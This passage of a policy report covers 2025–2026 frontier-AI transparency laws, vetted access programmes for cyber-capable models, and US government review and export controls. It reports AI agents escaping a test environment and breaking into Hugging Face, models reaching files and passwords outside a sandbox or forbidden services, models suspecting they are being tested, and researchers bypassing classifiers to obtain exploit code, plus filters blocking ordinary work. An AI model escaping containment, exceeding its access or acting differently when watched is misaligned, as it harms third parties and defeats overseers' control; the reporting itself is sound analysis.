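Anthropic covered all five and published more than SB 53 requires. The law does not require results on surveillance or influence operations, where Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor, because those harms fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not what they found.

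Passing this check is weak evidence that Anthropic's conclusions, such as the CB-2 rating, were right. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds. A company that underestimates a risk after a serious assessment would probably not be liable.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, copies California's transparency report requirement almost word for word. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, while California allows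 15 days.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. Large developers must help fund the office and file a statement with it listing their ownership and contacts. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, so New York could later require more detailed system cards without passing another law.

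In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Large developers must publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which could make models easier to compare. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

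The annual audit is new in American AI law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains its rules. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted material, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and forbid copying. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "internal controls".

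The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This gives auditors a stronger position than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve what METR published. But the developer makes the redactions, and even the state receives only the redacted copy.

Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as a move from documenting safety procedures to showing that they work as intended. That is true of the procedures, but an auditor could find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. Latham & Watkins also expect few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

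| Law | Who | What | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories with general-purpose models | Model documentation | Business customers, and the AI Office on request | Kept up to date | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act and Code | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | Framework and Model Report | AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Framework within five business days of confirmation, Model Report by market launch | Same |
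| California SB 53 | All frontier developers | Basic transparency report | Public | By deployment | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Risk summaries in the transparency report | Public | By deployment | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
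| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The same reports as in California, plus a disclosure statement | Public, and the new state office | Disclosure statement at least every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar reports, plus an independent audit | Public, Attorney General and emergency management agency | Audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

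Illinois would also accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of new models.

### Missing cards and minimal cards

SB 53 makes it difficult to justify a missing system card with the explanations that companies gave in 2025. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to any third party, even if only to subscribers who pay $200 a month. An "experimental" release is exempt only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which would be hard to argue for a release with hundreds of millions of users.

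Developers could still justify not publishing a report by claiming that a model is not a frontier model. The legal test is the computing power used to train the model, which developers often keep secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a report was required. The law also doesn't specify whether the computing power used to train a large model counts toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether an update is substantial enough to need a new report. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and one of its criteria is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

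The law does much less to ensure that a card is informative. A few pages of summaries could satisfy SB 53, which doesn't require companies to disclose test settings or training data, or to use a common format. Lawyers also have reasons to prefer a short, vague document, since a company can be fined for a misleading claim about catastrophic risk or for breaking a promise in its framework. xAI's 2026 card for Grok 4.5 focuses on capabilities and gives less space to safety. But xAI was slow to document Grok 4 before any law required it to, so the company's habits may explain this better than legal advice.

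Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 includes unfavourable results that California did not require, which is evidence that companies are not generally cutting their reports to the legal minimum. Anthropic published long cards before SB 53, so the law does not explain their detail. The stronger argument for the law is that it sets a deadline for companies that would otherwise publish late or not at all. From 2028, Illinois auditors will be able to compare published summaries with the unredacted originals, but a brief summary that meets the legal minimum would still pass.

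## 2025 to 2026: access for vetted cybersecurity and biology users

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made several very narrow releases, giving a model only to customers they had vetted. They did this mainly because their models had become good at hacking. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who maintain the software and people who want to break into it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to illustrate the problem, since it might come from a programmer fixing a product before release or a thief with someone else's code. Security professionals also attack systems as part of their job. In penetration testing, a company hires them to break into its network and report how they did it. They often write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious.

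A classifier can't reliably distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal from the request alone. OpenAI therefore decided to find out more about the customer, since blocking every doubtful request would hinder defenders and allowing them all would help attackers. When OpenAI reviewed GPT-3 applications for production, it also asked who the users would be, but each approval covered only one application. Under the newer schemes, OpenAI approves a person or an organisation to use the model for many different tasks.

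### From identity checks to trusted access

An early step was organisation verification, which OpenAI announced in April 2025. Customers had to prove their identity with a government-issued document, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. This gives OpenAI a named person to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether that person works in security.

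OpenAI's models then improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In December OpenAI warned that future models might reach its High threshold for cyber capability and said it was preparing a trusted access programme.

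OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and ran classifiers to detect suspicious activity. It warned that these safeguards might also affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer restrictions, and companies could request access for a team. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. Approved users still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

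OpenAI expected that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight models that attackers could use freely. It wanted defenders to have such tools first, and it set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

In April OpenAI added further access levels for members who gave more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer refusals for security work. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* describes a plan to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, using objective identity checks so that OpenAI would not choose users arbitrarily.

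### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing in the same month. Glasswing gives vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Google later started a programme for vetted defenders too. The analyst firm Futurum points out in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that ordinary businesses therefore buy models that are less capable than the developers know their systems can be.

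OpenAI grouped its security offerings under the name Daybreak in May. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* lists three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use it with safeguards adjusted for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. The most permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as penetration testing. In June OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial.

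On 10 August OpenAI reorganised Daybreak into the Blue and Red tiers and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue customers use Sol without the cybersecurity filters, but the model still refuses requests it was trained to refuse. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at certain specialised tasks.

OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It intends Red for teams that develop exploits or simulate attacks with permission.

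### What the completion rates measure

OpenAI measured the effect with an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It gave each model requests for advanced security work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer, and counted how often the model responded. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these results:

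| Access | Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Out of 1,000 such requests, an ordinary customer would get 15 answered, a Blue customer 20, and a Red customer with the newest model 950. These figures measure how often a model agrees to a request, which is also how Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes the test. A model could therefore score 100% even if all its answers were useless.

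Blue shows only a small gain over standard access because the test consists of the sort of requests that Sol's own training leads it to refuse, even without the filters. Blue should help more with work such as incident response or checking a patch, where the filters are the main obstacle, but OpenAI published no comparable rate for those tasks.

GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in ExploitGym, a set of controlled tests. Sol scored higher when OpenAI asked the models to find and report flaws in a program, perhaps because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps, Sol with Blue access performed best and used fewer tokens, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* incorrectly reported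 that the new model won every test, while The Next Web noted both of Sol's wins.

ExploitGym scores are hard to compare across releases. The June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. In November, OpenAI reported a score of 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, although in August it had reported that this model was better than GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had moved to a new internal version of the test by August, which probably explains the apparent drop.

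OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber without a system card and promised to publish one later. OpenAI said in the launch post that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but not the Critical one. SB 53 required a report at launch only if the new version counted as a substantial modification under OpenAI's own framework. GPT-5.6-Cyber seems a reasonable candidate, since its completion rate was 95% instead of 1.5%. OpenAI could argue that Sol's card already covered the underlying model, but that card described a product that refused most of the requests GPT-5.6-Cyber was built to answer.

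### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, a version of GPT-6 Astra further trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. OpenAI rated it Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes a Critical model as one that, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with no need for step-by-step human direction.

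Only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber at first. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI planned to give all approved Red customers access over the following weeks, and on launch day it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer. This time OpenAI linked to a system card in its launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. Shao reports that this was more than five times as many Linux flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.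 That comes to about $1,300 per flaw, which a large software company or a well-funded criminal group could easily afford.

These results are better evidence of skill than a completion rate, because the researchers had to produce exploits that worked. But OpenAI's researchers chose the targets and directed the work, so a typical customer might find less. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

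A software flaw remains dangerous until the software's owner publishes a fix and users install it. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the owners had patched all the flaws. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* reported only that Mozilla had fixed many of the Firefox flaws, and CNA reported only that OpenAI had sent Linux's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Releasing the model to a few customers first gives maintainers some time to fix flaws, though attackers may find the same ones with other tools.

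OpenAI also had to consider that the model might act against its user's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, said customers worried that an agent testing their own company might do the same. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model which systems it may access.

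In a separate evaluation, OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would use a tempting but forbidden service that it could reach. The model avoided the service in 100% of tests with extra safety instructions and 99.93% without them, the equivalent of about seven violations in 10,000 runs. Because the model had trained on a similar situation, it may do worse in a customer's network that is very different from the simulation.

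### One security test under the controls

Suppose a hospital hires a small security firm to test its patient records system, and the firm wants to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI has to verify the testers' identities, make sure nobody else uses their access, and watch for work outside the agreed test.

Individual applicants show government-issued ID and go through know-your-customer checks like those for opening a bank account, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A firm can apply for its whole team. OpenAI also restricts the approved uses and requires legal attestations, formal statements the applicant can be held to.

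Individual members must then log in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret code. Someone who tricks a member into revealing a password cannot log in without the device. OpenAI originally announced that the rule would start on 1 September 2026, but its developer documentation gives a deadline one month later. Members without a key can still use ChatGPT with standard access.

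OpenAI requires registered internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber, which makes a stolen API key of little use to someone outside the customer firm's network. This requirement would not stop a dishonest employee or an intruder who had already taken over one of the firm's computers.

During the test, the firm specifies which of the hospital's systems the agent may attack. OpenAI advises customers to run the agent in an environment isolated from the open internet and sensitive working systems. Codex has an auto-review mode that checks actions requiring extra permissions before the agent carries them out and can block destructive ones. In August OpenAI "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode instead of full access, but did not require it.

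With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation and more frequent checks when a user requests something risky. But OpenAI still can't easily verify that a hospital, for example, has agreed to a security firm's test. If the firm lies about this, its attestation and identity records don't prevent the attack, but they make the firm easier to punish afterwards.

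Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that the tiers were "a good first step" but that defenders should not depend on the model's guardrails. He wanted customers to see what an agent is doing and divide their networks so that a mistake in one part cannot spread. Illumio sells products for dividing networks, but the Hugging Face incident supports his point, since the agents escaped an environment that OpenAI itself had set up.

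### Access through a partner

Most hospitals lack staff who could use a model like GPT-6 Cyber safely. OpenAI wants to reach such organisations through security and consulting companies, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco. A partner may use Blue or Red models in its work for customers, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the partner's access does not pass to the customer.

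A partner can serve customers with the model in two ways, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*. It can build the model into a product with a limited set of functions, so the customer sees selected results and can't send the model arbitrary requests. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether a suspected flaw is exploitable and give evidence for each verdict, which an analyst then reviews. A partner can also provide a managed service, in which its own trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome.

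Both arrangements resemble the narrow applications OpenAI's reviewers preferred in 2020. A customer who can only ask whether a server needs a patch has little chance to misuse the model. The partner's staff have much more freedom, so OpenAI relies on a few companies to control their employees and decide which jobs to accept. OpenAI reviews each applicant before helping the applicant build and test a service, and warns that applying does not guarantee access.

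Developers also sell packaged security products. In December 2025 OpenAI was testing Aardvark, an agent that scans code for flaws and proposes patches. By May 2026 Daybreak included Codex Security, which combines a model with software for carrying out security work step by step. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that both companies were looking to expand their security products. They therefore use vetted access to make money as well as to limit misuse. OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software business that same month. GPT-6 Cyber was its fourth cybersecurity model of the year.

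### Vetted access in biology

Biology has the same dual-use problem, since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask what makes a virus spread more easily. Some vetted access in biology predates Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic exempted certain users from its biological classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Such exemptions are needed because biological filters also block harmless work, as OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent did.

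The case for giving many defenders access is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that the model is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so broad access gives defenders a chance to act first. A software company can send users a patch within days of learning about a flaw, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute, so a short head start would help defenders less in biology.

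Some of the cybersecurity controls also have no good equivalent in biology. A penetration test has a specific target, whose owner can give permission, and a monitor can look for actions against anything else. A question about a virus involves no owner who could consent, so the developer has to rely more on the applicant's profession and institution. These can be unreliable evidence, as OpenAI found when a GPT-4 tester ordered a chemical. The gap in Anthropic's screening of its contractors shows that a provider must also keep track of who is exempt.

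### Who is left out and who might get in

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The completion rates partly support this complaint, since defenders with Blue access usually get a refusal when they ask for help proving that a flaw is exploitable. An attacker's modified open model is probably weaker, but it can be more useful because it will not refuse the same request.

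OpenAI could answer that these researchers should apply for Red. Applying is easier for an established company than for a volunteer who maintains open-source software and has no employer to vouch for them, though individuals can apply to both tiers. OpenAI also says it uses significant computing power to find and fix flaws in open-source software for free. The volunteer may get a useful patch that way, but OpenAI decides which software to examine.

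Defenders in some countries have a harder time getting access. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* reports that OpenAI was tightening restrictions for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Yubico sells the keys, so it has an interest in praising strict security, but it has little reason to invent this detail. These restrictions may keep out hostile state hackers who could otherwise pose as researchers. They would also exclude honest security staff at a hospital in the same country, while attackers there could still download open-weight models.

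Vetting can also shut out people who suddenly need a model's help. Goller said that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July attack, which OpenAI's agents had carried out. He thought Blue would fix this problem, but it would help only organisations that had applied before an attack or that OpenAI could approve within hours.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. Each new customer adds employees who might misuse the model and computers that someone might break into. A hardware key makes it harder for an approved user to share a password, but the user can still share a screen. Anthropic has already had to deal with reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to vetted users. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that wanted to distil its models.

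The balance between these risks depends on the model. OpenAI justified broad access to GPT-5.6 by arguing that it fixed flaws better than it exploited them, but expected this advantage for defenders to shrink as models improved. A few months later, GPT-6 Cyber produced hundreds of working exploits, so a leak would now do more damage and the case for starting with a few customers is stronger. The case for strict vetting is much weaker for everyday work such as reviewing one's own code, so it matters whether Blue works well and is easy to join.

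Vetted users also have less power to refuse a change in terms, because they may have no comparable model to switch to. In late October 2026 OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that from the end of November it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson reports that some members feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said the company had since made clear that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse. OpenAI needs some records of high-risk sessions to catch impostors, but those records can also reveal researchers' unpublished methods and flaws in their clients' networks.

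## June to November 2026: one model in two versions, and government review before release

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber specially for vetted customers. Anthropic instead released one model under two names on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of organisations that defend networks or run critical infrastructure could use Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off both.

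### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners in April, it said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that those safeguards were ready. Both models belong to the "Mythos class", a tier above Opus, and they differ only in their safeguards. For either model, a million tokens cost $10 as input and $50 as output, which was less than half of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

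Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a few life scientists a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

Anthropic can use this approach to serve both the public and vetted users with one model, and can change what each group gets by adjusting the filters. But the public version still has the full capability behind those filters, so anyone who gets past them has something close to Mythos 5.

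### The path of a request through Fable 5

Fable 5's classifiers screen requests and answers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier detects one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch, which is called a fallback.

In cybersecurity, the classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which a defender might need to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are also blocked because they resemble the ambiguous ones, though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A user who tricks the classifier slightly should then reach only harmless material, but the larger margin also blocks many ordinary requests.

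The biology filter was broader still. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it now sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

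The distillation filter looks for people collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model, which might lack safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the launch, Fable 5 also, by design, gave worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 is more useful than refusing to answer, because a student who asks Fable 5 how cells make proteins still gets a good answer. But the fallback does not help a scientist who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not solve their problem.

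In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 made no progress on attack tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Testers who did try in a public bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short testing period. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely, which is one reason it required customers to accept 30 days of data retention.

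### More than 95% of sessions

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in its early data involved no fallback, so filters wrongly redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The figure does not show how many of the fallbacks were mistakes. Anthropic said that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests, but the launch post gives no false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that the classifiers redirect). The figure also counts sessions, not individual fallbacks, and a long session may contain several.

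The average also doesn't show differences between professions. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 sessions come from biologists and security staff, and Fable 5 redirects work in all of those sessions and no others. Then 96% of sessions would have no fallback, even though these specialists could not use Fable 5 properly for their jobs. People who expect a fallback may also take such work elsewhere, which would raise the percentage of sessions without a fallback but not make the filters more accurate.

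### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept releasing models in pairs, with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked requests about 55% less often than Fable 5.1's, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

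If cybersecurity and biology account for all the blocks, these percentages suggest that roughly three quarters of the blocks by Fable 5.1's older filters were for cybersecurity. Out of 1,000 blocks, the 750 for cybersecurity would fall to 300 and the 250 for biology to 150, leaving 450.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks it removed were probably mistaken. But the count includes both correct and mistaken blocks, so it would also fall if the filter missed more dangerous requests. Independent jailbreak tests of both versions would help show which explanation is right.

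Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. Claude Enterprise customers can also use it without joining the cybersecurity programme, through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits what they can do with the model, much as OpenAI's partners limit what their own customers can do.

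During training, Anthropic also limited how much the model improved at some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language model architectures. Bypassing a classifier cannot unlock a skill the model never learned, but vetted customers do not get that skill either.

The filters on users' requests also do little about harmful actions the model takes without being asked. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox 3.1% of the time, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models were more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

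### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch. His administration had generally opposed AI regulation, but Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws had worried some officials. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Trump declined to sign that draft in May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. The final order allows up to 30 days.

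The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a review process within 60 days. It has four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber capability.
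3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although Prairie Public describes them as coming before public release. The public could wait longer, because the order sets no limit on how long access can stay limited to the partners.

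The order states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section to create one, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later the government used one of those powers against Anthropic.

### The export control order

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

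An API key identifies an account, and even a company's verified account does not show which employees hold foreign passports. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

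When Anthropic tested other models on the same problems, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique reached only into the safety margin and gave attackers nothing new. This marginal-risk argument is strong for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it doesn't rule out someone extending the technique to reach capabilities that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result.

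In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

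On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. This version, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were known and vetted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The original 95% figure predates this change.

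Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much the attacker gains beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack the technique helps with
- how little effort the attacker needs
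- how easily others can find the technique

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. An agreed scale might have helped the government and the company discuss the report before the order. The score would still depend on tests, so the two sides would also need to agree on who runs them.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

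OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limit covered the cheaper Terra and Luna as well as Sol, the most capable version. OpenAI had found that all three improved strongly on a test of building exploits.

Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* states that the company had told the government which partners were participating. In a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo describes a much stronger role and suggests that officials could have kept a customer out.

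OpenAI used the preview to test its safeguards on real work. As with ChatGPT agent, a second model could review content flagged by a classifier, and GPT-5.6 might pause mid-answer during the review. Legitimate users might therefore face delays as well as refusals. The 20 companies could report these problems, but their use of the model, like that of DALL-E 2's first users, was unlikely to show how malicious users would behave.

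OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When reporters described this as government clearance, a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said the companies alone decided timing and scope.

### A framework the public could not read

The executive order gave the agencies until 1 August to design the review process. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day.

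The government had still not published the framework by 13 October. That day, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not stop all such sharing, because Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its November release.

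### What was voluntary and what was binding

| Date in 2026 | Event | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Binding on federal agencies, voluntary for developers |
| 12 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding on Anthropic |
| 26 June | Return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations | Anthropic needed the government's approval |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6's limited preview | Voluntary, at the government's request |
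| 30 June | End of the export controls | Anthropic was free to restore access |
| 9 July | General release of GPT-5.6 | No permission needed, according to the White House |
| 3 August | Final framework | Voluntary, with unpublished terms |

The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, but the company chose a complete shutdown as the only reliable way to comply. OpenAI had more freedom, and Fortune (2026) noted that it described its own limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor's best models off the market. It could legally have refused, but it would have risked a binding order that might have delayed GPT-5.6 for longer.

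### Who should choose the first users

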